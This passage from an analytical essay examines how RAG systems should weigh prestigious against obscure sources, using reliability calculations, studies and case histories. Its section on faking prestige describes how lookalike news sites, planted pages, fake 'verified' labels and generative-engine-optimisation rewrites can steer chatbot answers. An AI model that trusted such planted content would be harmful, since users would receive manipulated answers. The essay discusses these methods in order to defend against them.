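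In the last two situations a system should side with a single obscure source, even though the prestigious source has the better general record. If the system cannot tell whether a claim falls within the prestigious source's subject, and both cases are equally likely, it can use the average of 90 and 60 per cent. The prestigious source is then right in only 56 per cent of disagreements.

"Five to one" means that evidence like this is five times as likely to appear when the obscure claim is true as when it is false. For example, an interview with someone who took part in the events might appear on 10 per cent of pages making a true claim and 2 per cent of pages making a false one. If the 70 per cent figure came from pages that all had such interviews, it would already reflect them, and a system should not count them again.

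The 90 per cent figure also has to apply to disputed questions. Most statements on a large website are uncontroversial, so a site can be right about nearly everything it publishes and still have a mediocre record on points where other sources contradict it.

### Why copies count once

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) showed in *Experts* that when one source repeats another's claim, the repetition adds evidence only if the second source is more likely to repeat the claim when it is true than when it is false.

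A site that copies everything, or a random 40 per cent of what it finds, is as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one, so its agreement adds no evidence. A site that checks stories before copying them does add some evidence. If it repeats 95 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.6. In the example above, this would lower the chance that the prestigious source is right from 79 to 71 per cent. A fully independent second source would lower it to 62 per cent.

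Goldman uses this result to argue against simply counting experts. A smaller group can provide stronger evidence than a larger one if its members are more reliable and reach their views more independently. Language models don't reliably follow this rule, since including one source's claim twice can reverse which claim they favor.

*When experts disagree* (2006) disputes the principle that opinions add nothing unless they are independent, arguing that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt this principle is that people choose whom to copy. If a careful editor regularly reprints one blog, that choice is some evidence that the blog is reliable, even if the editor never checks an individual story. The system should raise its estimate of the blog's reliability, but it should not count each reprint as independent confirmation of the story. Links between websites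 can provide the same kind of evidence, which is part of the case for link authority.

### What a layperson can check

Goldman asked more broadly how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He distinguishes a real expert, who knows many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions, from a "reputational expert", whom people widely believe to be one. Prestige is direct evidence only that people believe a source is an expert.

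When experts disagree, a layperson can use five kinds of evidence to judge between them: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree with each side, other experts' opinions of each side's competence, each side's interests, and each side's past record. Credentials and most other forms of prestige reflect other experts' opinions of competence, so a prestige heuristic leaves out the other four kinds of evidence.

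Arguments can help a reader decide which expert to trust, even if the reader cannot judge whether the premises are true. If one expert answers every point the other makes and gets no reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth delivery is a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters can learn it. A generator could compare the arguments on the two toaster pages without knowing the history of kitchen appliances.

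A source's interests are often easier to check than its competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The people who run a website promoting Scotland similarly have a reason to welcome a story about a Scottish inventor.

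Goldman considers an expert's past record perhaps the best evidence of all. Laypeople can use it because some answers become easy to check later, even for those who couldn't judge them at first. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who can't fix an engine can tell whether it starts after the repair.

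Prestige can build on such checks. If people have confirmed that certain experts are often right, they have some reason to trust those whom these experts train or recommend. A respected name can therefore be evidence of accuracy even for someone who has never tested it. But this depends on somebody having checked the first experts' answers, and some subjects provide few checked answers. People can see the next day that a weather forecast was wrong, but they may never notice an error about who invented the toaster, because it has no practical effect on them.

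Goldman's conclusion is mixed, because laypeople can seldom find the records they need. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem as he framed it, though it agrees that a novice has very poor prospects of settling the question alone. The designer of a RAG system is better placed than a juror, because software can check thousands of a site's past claims against known answers before any user asks a question.

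### A test that favoured prestige

The best direct evidence for using prestige in RAG comes from the final experiment in *AuthorityBench*, published in March 2026. Yao and colleagues used Bing to collect ten web pages for each of their 120 yes-or-no questions. The model that picked authoritative pages for the generator received only the pages' URLs, not the question or the pages' text.

For comparison, the team also kept pages by their relevance to the question, and by their usefulness for answering it as judged by the model. The table shows accuracy when the generator received one page:

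| Model | No filter | Most relevant page | Most useful page | Most authoritative address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 63.3% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8% | 37.5% | 49.2% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 42.5% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

Filtering by authority worked best for every model, and it also worked best when the generator received three or five pages. The gain cannot come only from having fewer pages, because keeping the single most relevant page made four of the five models worse.

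The size of the gain is less certain. Qwen3-8B answered 16 more questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B answered seven more. With 120 questions, each score could easily be off by eight or nine points. All five models answered the same questions from the same pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be.

The choice of questions matters more, because weak sources tend to mislead on these topics. Yao and colleagues also deliberately mixed pages with high and low PageRank. Without a filter, the models got 51 to 58 per cent right, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Llama 3 8B scored below 50 per cent when it used the most relevant page, which suggests that the pages matching the question best often supported the wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that prestige helps when unreliable pages are common and closely match the question.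 Health myths probably meet those conditions, but many other questions do not.

Filtering by authority raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 18.3 points on the original questions. Suppose it lowers accuracy by 25 points on questions for which the official page is out of date. Over a mixture of the two kinds, filtering would still help unless more than about 42 per cent of the questions had an outdated official page. So prestige could be a useful default even if it fails fairly often, but nobody has measured the real mixture.

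The results also do not justify treating prestigious pages as nearly always right. If Qwen3-14B had just repeated the answer on its one page, that page would have been right about 77 per cent of the time. The true figure could be higher, since some pages may not have answered the question and the model may have misread others. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that PageRank can undervalue new and specialist sources, such as a respected academic blog with more expertise in its subject than a higher-scoring news aggregator.

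### How far news ratings agree

Human experts have rated thousands of news outlets for quality, so researchers can at least check whether the raters agree. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 domains, including sets from the company NewsGuard, the website Media Bias/Fact Check and a group of professional fact-checkers. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

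The researchers also combined the ratings into one score from 0 to 1, leaving NewsGuard out because its rules forbid publishing such combinations. Reuters scored 1.00, *The Economist* 0.93 and *The New York Times* 0.86. Infowars scored 0.05 and Natural News 0.00. Fame did not guarantee a high score, since HuffPost got 0.72 and Fox News 0.53.

This is good evidence that experts can tell the best outlets from the worst. Ordinary readers may be able to as well. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) cites research in which the public's trust ratings for sources tracked fact-checkers' assessments. A well-known name can therefore be a useful clue in news if it is known for the quality of its reporting and not only for its audience.

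The ratings are much less useful as probabilities. A score of 0.86 does not mean that 86 per cent of an outlet's claims are true, and raters disagree about individual outlets. Common Dreams, a left-leaning American site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check but 0.03 from the professional fact-checkers. The share of sites with low scores also depends on the rater. The fact-checkers gave scores below 0.60 to 80 per cent of the domains they rated, while the company Ad Fontes Media did so for 29 per cent, partly because the fact-checkers rated mostly poor sites.

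NewsGuard's quality ratings only partly measure accuracy. According to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), an outlet earns 22 of 100 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 12.5 for regularly correcting errors. It earns other points for practices such as disclosing who owns the site. An outlet that repeatedly published falsehoods but met every other standard would score 78, well above the 60 that NewsGuard treats as the minimum for basic credibility. Few outlets probably fit this description, because one that keeps publishing falsehoods is likely to fail other standards too.

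Raters can agree and still be wrong. Lin and colleagues note that a bias common to all six sets of ratings would also appear in the combined score. They add that every outlet's work varies in quality, and that low-quality sites often reprint accurate stories from the Associated Press. A system that rejected those pages because of the site's rating would lose correct information.

### Scoring sites by their facts

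In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) scored websites directly by how often their facts were correct, ignoring links. Software extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, such as Barack Obama's nationality, from more than two billion pages. The system then had to estimate which facts were true and which sites were accurate, although each estimate depends on the other.

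The system solved this by repeating two calculations. It could start by assuming that every site was right 80 per cent of the time, or it could start from Freebase, a public database of facts. It first calculated how likely each fact was to be true from the sites that stated it. It then scored each site's accuracy as the average probability of its facts, so a site whose three facts had probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 would score 0.75. It used the new scores to recalculate the probabilities, and continued until the figures settled.

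The calculation is similar to the earlier one for famous and obscure sources but allows more than two answers. This makes independent agreement much stronger evidence, because two sources that make separate mistakes are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources, each right 70 per cent of the time, agree on one answer, while a third source, right 90 per cent of the time, gives another. The answer shared by the two sources is then correct 85 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when only two answers are possible. The assumption of equally likely mistakes fails for hoaxes and popular myths, which lead many people to the same wrong answer.

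The system also had to distinguish a site's errors from errors made by the software that extracted facts from it. In the paper's example, four pages correctly give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two do not mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality process these pages and produce 12 results for each country, so a simple count would make the two answers look equally likely. The Google team's model estimates the reliability of the extraction programs separately, so it can give less weight to results from the unreliable ones.

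Dong and colleagues compared their factual accuracy scores for 2,000 randomly chosen websites with the sites' PageRank and found almost no relationship. Of 15 gossip sites they also looked at, 14 were in the top 15 per cent of all sites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

They then checked ten facts by hand from each of 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9. Eighty-five sites passed the tests for correct, relevant and non-trivial facts. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial or off the subject, or because the software had misread the page, not because the sites were wrong. Only 20 of the 85 that passed had a PageRank score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

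These results show that accurate sites can have few important links and that popular sites can be unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that links are useless as a guide to accuracy. The figure of 20 out of 85 should be compared with the share among all sites. If fewer than 24 per cent of all sites score above 0.5, accurate sites are more likely than average to have a high PageRank. The gossip sites also came from a list, so they cannot represent popular sites in general.

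The accuracy scores also have problems. Many of the answers the team used to judge the system came from Freebase, and simple facts about famous people may not predict how well a site handles disputed medical evidence. The system also had no way to detect copying across billions of pages, so it would probably have judged the MacMasters story true when many sites repeated it, and lowered the score of a blog that contradicted it. Scoring sites by their facts can therefore repeat the mistake of a prestige heuristic if the system infers those facts from popular agreement.

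### Wikipedia against Britannica

A well-known comparison from 2005 shows how much a difference in prestige can exaggerate a difference in accuracy. Wikipedia was four years old and anyone could edit it, while the *Encyclopædia Britannica* dated from 1768 and its contributors had included more than 110 Nobel laureates. The journal *Nature* sent experts 42 pairs of articles on scientific subjects. The experts found 162 errors in Wikipedia (3.9 per article) and 123 in Britannica (2.9 per article), according to *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005) in The Signpost, the Wikipedia community's newspaper. Each encyclopaedia had four serious errors, according to Times Higher Education's *Wikipedia matches Encyclopaedia Britannica for science, peer review finds* (2005).

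Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that *Nature* fully retract its study. The company said *Nature* had sent one reviewer only the 350-word introduction to Britannica's 6,000-word article on lipids, then counted missing material as omissions. It also said that *Nature* had joined parts of two articles with text of its own, and that reviewers had assessed pieces from Britannica's yearbooks and its encyclopaedia for students. According to the company, *Nature* had not checked the reviewers' claims, and dozens of the supposed errors were not errors. The company also objected to the headline, which said Wikipedia came close to Britannica, because the study's figures gave Wikipedia a third more errors. *Nature* replied in an editorial on 30 March 2006, according to the timeline in UC San Diego's *The Wikipedia vs. Britannica Debate*.

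Britannica's complaint about extracts is serious, because cutting an article creates omissions that readers of the full article would not see. Reviewers' mistakes are harder to interpret, since they could have inflated both error counts.

For a system choosing between the two encyclopaedias, the ratio of their errors matters more than the total. Suppose each article made 100 separate statements and every error was a false statement. Wikipedia would then be right about 96 per cent of the time and Britannica 97 per cent. If their errors were independent, Britannica would be right in about 57 per cent of their disagreements. If 40 of the errors attributed to Britannica were not errors, and all of Wikipedia's were real, the figure would rise to about 66 per cent. Either result would justify a mild preference for Britannica, but clear evidence for Wikipedia's version should override it.

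The study covered only science articles, so it doesn't measure Wikipedia's accuracy on obscure biographies, where the toaster hoax lasted for a decade. Both encyclopaedias have also changed since 2005.

### When standing should carry weight

The calculation uses prestige as a proxy for r, how often the source is right about claims of this kind at the time it makes them. Prestige can be a good proxy if the source loses standing when it makes errors, the claim is within the source's subject, the claim is current, and the source's errors are independent of other sources' errors.

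Prestige tracks accuracy only if a source that is wrong loses standing. NewsGuard builds this into its ratings by giving points for avoiding falsehoods and correcting errors, but a score based on links doesn't penalize errors. Journal rank has a similar weakness, because failed replications do little to reduce a paper's citations.

The speed of the response also matters, as a case at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows. On 19 November 2025, the agency changed a page about vaccine safety. The old text reported no link between vaccines and autism and cited a 2013 CDC study, according to HealthDay's *Health experts alarmed after CDC revises autism webpage* (2025). The new text called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". According to several CDC officials cited in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about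 autism and vaccines*, political appointees made the change without input from the relevant staff. A department spokesperson told Good Morning America that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* describes immediate distrust among researchers, so the CDC page quickly lost standing with specialists. But its address, its official status and the links it had gained from other sites over many years did not change when the text did. Yao and colleagues found that models associate .gov addresses with higher authority, so a model that relied on the address would have given the new text as much weight as the old.

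The claim also has to fall within the source's expertise, which may be narrower than it appears. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts that on 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted a "fact check" stating that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". The WHO is an authority on infectious disease, but how far tiny particles travel through air is also a question of physics. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* reports that most of the WHO's expert group on preventing infection were clinicians with a background in hospital infections. The group seems to have given the evidence for airborne spread only limited attention throughout 2020.

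Specialists elsewhere had argued since early in the pandemic that the virus spread through the air. *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation* describes an open letter in which 239 scientists from 32 countries asked the WHO to revise its advice. The WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing. MacBride writes in *Overconfidence kills* that the WHO took nearly two years to accept airborne transmission.

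A system could reasonably have given the WHO extra weight in March 2020, because much was uncertain and many people were making false claims about the virus. But it should not have treated the words "fact check" as settling the matter once specialists had published evidence against the claim. It also should not have counted the letter's 239 signatories as independent sources, since people who sign the same letter have usually drawn on much of the same research.

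Advice can also go out of date while its publisher remains prestigious. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended keeping peanut out of children's diets until age three. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* says that the advice to delay such foods rested on expert opinion alone. In 2008 the academy reported no convincing evidence for delaying peanut, but gave no further guidance, according to *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines*. In 2015 a randomised trial found that giving peanut to high-risk infants between 4 and 11 months old reduced peanut allergy at age five by 81 per cent. New national guidelines in 2017 recommended early introduction.

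*Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* reports a study of American health records in which the incidence of peanut allergy was 0.79 per cent before the guidance changed and 0.45 per cent after the 2017 guidelines. The fall is consistent with the trial but could have other causes. A RAG system that retrieved the 2000 advice because of the academy's name would now give parents the opposite of the current recommendation. Any older leaflets and parenting pages that copied the 2000 advice would make that advice look better supported.

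Always choosing the newest page would have replaced the old peanut advice with better advice, but it would also have replaced the CDC's accurate text on autism with a false claim. A page is current in the relevant sense if it takes account of the best available evidence, and its publication date alone cannot establish that. The peanut guidelines changed because of a randomised trial, while critics of the new CDC page said it contradicted the best available science.

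Independence may be the hardest condition for prestigious sources to meet, because they often rely on one another, as newspapers and Wikipedia did in the toaster case. Goldman notes that people in the same field commonly take their views from the same third parties.

Suppose a system retrieves the MacMasters story from a newspaper, a book and a government website, each right 90 per cent of the time, and finds one obscure blog that contradicts them. If it treats the three as independent, it will calculate a 99.7 per cent chance that MacMasters invented the toaster, or 98 per cent after allowing for evidence that favours the blog five to one. If it recognises that all three repeat one original claim, the chance falls to 79 per cent before it considers that evidence and 44 per cent afterwards, so it would favour the blog's account.

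## Can prestige be faked?

Prestige can be faked because a system that rewards it has to recognise it from signs, such as a familiar name, an official web address or a confident tone. People can copy most of these signs without earning the reputation behind them, and the more a system rewards a sign, the more reason they have to copy it. Spammers did this to search engines by building pages just to link to one another, which TrustRank tried to counter. A RAG system gives forgers more signs to copy, because the generator also processes any claims about the source in the page's text.

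Someone can fake prestige by choosing a name that resembles a trusted one, publishing on a respected site that accepts outside content, falsely stating on a page that its content has been verified, or imitating the style of an authoritative text. A defence against one of these methods often does nothing against the others.

### Names that resemble trusted ones

Some political groups run websites that look like local newspapers. Journalists call these sites "pink slime", after a meat filler that producers supposedly added to ground beef without labeling it. NewsGuard's *Just in time for the midterms*, from 2022, describes about 1,200 such sites that the company Metric Media set up to promote Republicans. It also describes a network on the left with titles such as *The Arizona Independent* and *The Ohio Independent*.

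Other operators copy real outlets. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) cites reports that an operation called Doppelganger created more than 700 fake news sites by imitating the designs of legitimate media. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that state-backed propaganda outlets increasingly do this, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

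In September 2026, before the US midterm elections, NewsGuard's analysts published in *Politico* an audit of seven chatbots. Their election prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites made to look like local news. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 per cent of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

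| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT led Copilot by only four answers. In 7.7 per cent of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

The audit doesn't show that the chatbots cited the sites because of their newspaper-like names. The prompts involved twelve particular sites, and a chatbot might cite one because few others had covered the same race. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often, which may explain much of the difference. To measure the effect of the name, researchers would have to present the same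 article once under the newspaper-like title and once under the name of the group that paid for it. The audit also counted affiliations instead of errors, and a partisan article can be accurate.

NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it gains from evidence that chatbots need them. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show its ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. This financial interest doesn't mean the counts are wrong, but nobody has repeated the audit independently.

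In an earlier audit that did concern false claims, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in June 2024 on false stories from a Russian-linked network of 167 sites posing as local news. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) was more favourable to chatbots, finding that they failed less often than search engines, although both linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates. But the two failure rates measure somewhat different things, because NPR counted a search engine as failing when the relevant links on its first page offered only false information, and a chatbot as failing when, for example, it repeated a false story or left a false premise unchallenged.

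The best defence against a misleading name is to look up who owns the exact web address and how long the site has existed. *The Alaska Independent* registered its website on 30 May 2026. The *Juneau Independent*, an unrelated local news outlet, reported that the company American Independent Media was behind the new site and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind *The Alaska Navigator*. Neither title gives readers this information. A model's memory of names is a poor substitute for this check, because models don't reliably recognise even real outlets by their social media handles.

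### Borrowed addresses and false badges

Many respected sites carry pages that their editors did not write, including sponsored articles, user posts and material from commercial partners. These pages have genuine addresses, so checking the address doesn't distinguish them from the site's own work. A site-level score rates them as highly as the rest of the site.

In March 2024, Google announced a policy against the commercial form of this practice, which it called "site reputation abuse", and began enforcing it that May. The policy covers pages that a third party places on a site mainly to exploit the site's ranking. Google's example was payday loan reviews on a trusted educational website. The policy allows other outside content, such as the agency reports and guest columns that newspapers have good reasons to run. It applies only to Google Search, so a retriever with its own index would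 need its own way to score outside material separately from the host.

A "verified" label is even easier to fake, because the forger only has to type it. In Kumar and Chopra's tests, models readily accepted an answer attributed to a "verified source", even when it appeared inside a retrieved document. A generator cannot determine from the sentence alone whether anyone checked the claim. The sensible defence is to accept verification only from a record that the page's author can't edit, such as a fact-checking database that the system queries directly, and to treat the word "verified" on the page as an unproven claim.

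Third-party badges can also lose their value. The blue check on Twitter, now X, used to indicate that an account was authentic. NewsGuard later found that accounts with the check produced 74 per cent of the platform's most viral false or unsubstantiated claims about the Israel-Hamas war. X also boosted posts from these accounts, so the figure partly reflects their reach. Still, a model that learned from older text to trust the check would now be relying on an outdated signal.

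### Does an authoritative tone work?

Rewriting pages so that AI tools feature them more is called generative engine optimisation, a term from *GEO* (2023), by Aggarwal and colleagues. They took the top five Google results for each question, had a language model rewrite one, and gave all five to GPT-3.5 to write an answer. They tried nine kinds of rewrite, one of which made the page sound more persuasive and authoritative.

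The table shows six conditions. Visibility is the page's share of the words in the answer, with earlier sentences counting for more. For the impression score, GPT-3.5 rated qualities such as the page's influence on the answer, and the researchers rescaled the ratings for comparison.

| Rewrite | Visibility | Impression score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.9 |
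| Citations added | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| More fluent prose | 24.7 | 21.9 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | 24.7 |

Aggarwal and colleagues report no significant improvement from the authoritative tone and conclude that such systems are already somewhat robust to it. But their table lists the tone among the high-performing methods, and its impression score was the third highest of the nine. It may have raised the scores GPT-3.5 gave as a judge more than it changed what GPT-3.5 wrote. The tone worked best on debate questions and in history.

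Quoting and citing credible sources worked better than sounding like one. The text may have borrowed prestige from those sources, but quotations and statistics also give the generator more material to use, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, points out that the test didn't strictly require the added statistics and references to be true. A forger could therefore gain from inventing them, unless the system checks that the quoted source exists and contains the quoted words.

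A later test with Gemini gave a similar order, with an authoritative tone helping much less than other changes to the text. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that, on one set of questions, an authoritative rewrite raised a page's visibility from about 20 to 24, a more fluent one to nearly 28, and the researchers' own method to about 44.

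Marketing firms often cite the 2023 results to promise 40 per cent more visibility in ChatGPT. Martinez reviewed 45 studies and rejects that reading, because the pages tested were already in the model's input. General rules for rewriting transferred poorly from one setting to another, and rewrites meant to attract citations could make a page harder to retrieve. No technique in the survey had a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether a tool found a page. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most of these methods were useless or harmful, while conventional search engine optimisation still worked. Someone trying to fake prestige would therefore probably do better to improve a page's search ranking than to tailor its prose to the generator.

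### How hard is it to place a page?

Mochizuki and Noguchi approached the problem from the attacker's side. They classed each cited publisher by how hard it would be to get planted content onto its site:

| Class | Publishers |
|---|---|
| Primary | The official site of the party in the question |
| Opponent | The sites of rival parties |
| High barrier | Government and academia |
| Medium barrier | News media, and companies with an editorial process |
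| Low barrier | Open platforms and self-owned sites |

This scale differs sharply from popularity, since a hugely popular open platform such as YouTube belongs in the lowest class.

In May 2026 the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search, about the policies of five American and eight Japanese parties. They used 33 question templates and three invented user profiles, which produced 3,861 answers. GPT-5 took 67.2 per cent of its citations in the United States and 83.1 per cent in Japan from the party's own site, and at most 0.1 per cent from low-barrier sources. Gemini cited low-barrier sources more than the other two models did (12.9 per cent of its citations in the United States and 17.2 per cent in Japan), and Claude cited medium-barrier sources more than the others did (59.3 and 37.1 per cent). The user's political views and knowledge made almost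 no difference.

On questions about the Republicans, the ruling party in the United States, 0.9 per cent of Claude's citations, 0.9 per cent of Gemini's and 10.3 per cent of GPT-5's went to the party's own site. For the other American parties, the figures were 21.3 per cent for Claude, 19.8 per cent for Gemini and 86.8 per cent for GPT-5. Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are easier targets. But three of the four American opposition parties, the Greens, the Libertarians and the Constitution Party, attract much less news coverage, so party size may explain the gap better than being in power. Citing newspapers instead of a party's site can also improve an answer, since parties leave out what embarrasses them, as Mochizuki and Noguchi acknowledge.

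The study identifies where planted content could enter but does not establish whether any did. Its classes are also broad, so preprints and peer-reviewed papers both count as academic.

GPT-5 almost entirely avoided low-barrier sources, which seems to conflict with the NewsGuard audit, where ChatGPT cited partisan lookalikes more than any other chatbot. The difference may be partly due to the questions, since a party's policy has an obvious official source and a local race may not. Mochizuki and Noguchi's sorting method may also matter. Their low-barrier class was meant to include fake newspapers, but they had two AI models identify each publisher from its address and registration data, and checked by hand only when the two disagreed. A lookalike that both models misidentified as a real news outlet would have counted as news media.

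### When ignoring prestige makes deception easier

Copying the signs of prestige is much easier than earning a real reputation, which is a strong argument for giving reputation some weight. NewsGuard has counted 3,749 AI content farms, sites that publish machine-written articles with little human oversight. Putting a false sentence on a government health site, however, would require hacking the site or getting help from an insider, and specialists would probably notice the error.

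An unknown site can succeed without imitating anyone if the system doesn't check sites' reputations. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes tests by *The Washington Post* involving the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. ChatGPT cited it in 22 per cent of its answers and Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude at first used established voter guides run by nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. These figures show how much influence one person can gain over a subject, though not that the answers were wrong. A rule requiring a track record would probably have prevented this influence.

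Planted pages also reduce how much obscure sources should count. In the earlier calculation, contradiction by three independent obscure sources, each right 70 per cent of the time, reduced the chance that a famous source was right from 90 to 41 per cent. Suppose 30 per cent of the obscure pages on a subject are plants that always give the wrong answer. An obscure page is then right only 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), which is no better than a coin toss. If three such pages contradict the famous source, the famous source is still right about 91 per cent of the time, even if the pages' errors are independent. A system that kept using the 70 per cent figure would accept the three pages' answer.

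Judging pages only by their evidence doesn't solve this, because forgers can invent evidence. In the earlier example, interviews appeared on 10 per cent of true pages and 2 per cent of false ones, so an interview favoured the obscure claim five to one. If forgers invent enough interviews to raise the figure for false pages to 8 per cent, the ratio drops to 1.25 to one. The famous source's chance of being right against a single obscure page with an interview then rises from 44 to about 76 per cent.

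Ignoring prestige is most dangerous when anyone can add pages to the index, somebody benefits from a wrong answer, and the system cannot independently check the answer. Questions about candidates and health products often meet these conditions. The danger is greater for new subjects, where reputable outlets may have published so little that a few planted pages make up most of what the retriever finds. It is much smaller in a private index whose documents the developer has chosen, or when software can check a claim by repeating a calculation.

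Prestige offers less protection when a forger can get respected sources to repeat a claim. The toaster hoax reached a government website this way, without anyone hacking the site. A filter that admitted only established sources would have let the hoax through and kept out the blog that exposed it.

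## Which changes make a pipeline weigh sources better?

The most promising changes give a system better evidence than a source's name, such as how often the source has been right or where its claim originated. Several have worked well in experiments, but mostly on documents that the researchers wrote or labelled themselves. Other changes use scores that bring prestige back into the pipeline.

### Voting by estimated reliability

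A system can estimate how reliable its sources are by checking them against one another, without knowing the correct answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) do this before the system answers users. They don't label sources by reputation because reputation "does not necessarily reflect actual reliability".

Their system answers each of a set of test questions several times, using one source's documents each time. It then calculates a weight for every source:

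1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight.
3. For each source, calculate w, the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, leaving out any "I don't know".
4. Change the source's weight to N·w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and return to step 2 until the weights settle.

Suppose sources A, B and C answer ten questions. All three agree on one question. A and B agree against C on four, A and C agree against B on another four, and B and C agree against A on the tenth. With equal weights, A matches the chosen answer nine times, and B and C match it six times each. The new weights are 1.7 for A and 0.8 each for B and C, so A now outvotes the other two on the tenth question by 1.7 to 1.6. In the next round, A matches all ten chosen answers and the others match five each. The weights then settle at 2, 0.5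 and 0.5.

That is a good result if B and C make separate mistakes and agreed against A by chance. But suppose A is right about all ten questions, while B and C both copy a site that is wrong about six. B and C always agree, so each gets a weight of 2. A matches them only four times and gets 0.2. The system now gives little weight to its only accurate source, and it will apply these weights to new questions. Scoring sites by their facts, as Dong and colleagues did, has the same weakness.

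Hwang and colleagues tested the method on artificial sources, each with a set chance of giving true information. They used 200 questions to estimate the weights and 1,400 to test the answers. In one test, each of nine sources was right either 10 or 90 per cent of the time. Simple majority voting did much worse once five or more sources were usually wrong, but weighted voting lost little accuracy. Weighted voting would probably have done much worse too if the bad sources had all repeated the same false answers, because those answers would have won the first vote.

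The experiments also show that selecting sources by relevance as well as general reliability improves accuracy. With 1,000 sources, the system answered 68.9 per cent of questions correctly when it consulted the four most reliable sources, and 76.8 per cent when it consulted the four most reliable of those with a relevant document. Consulting all 1,000 raised accuracy only to 78.0 per cent and used over 100 times as much text.

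To test the system on real sources, the team estimated how often two politicians' claims were true. The estimates were 17.5 and 53.9 per cent, close to the 16.5 and 60.6 per cent based on verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. But the system checked the claims through Google News, so Google's ranking influenced the evidence, and some of the articles may have reported PolitiFact's verdicts.

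Weighted voting can correct prestige bias, because an obscure site can earn a high weight. Some other designs, such as filtering pages by the authority of their web addresses, build the bias in. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses a page's search rank to measure reliability, and suggests citation counts, author reputation and publication venue for academic searches. The design in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each type of source a score that the researchers chose by hand and did not check against any independent measure of credibility. They tested it on only ten queries, and it did worse than the ordinary system on two.

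Weights can also go out of date, for example when someone hacks a reliable account. The system in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates a source's score after each answer, according to how useful its documents were. This lets the score follow changes in the source, but a false document could raise its source's score if it was useful for writing a wrong answer.

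### Counting origins instead of pages

One remedy for copied errors is to trace each claim to its origin and count each origin once. In the example where B and C copy the same site, the system would then have one source on each side and would need evidence from the texts to choose between them.

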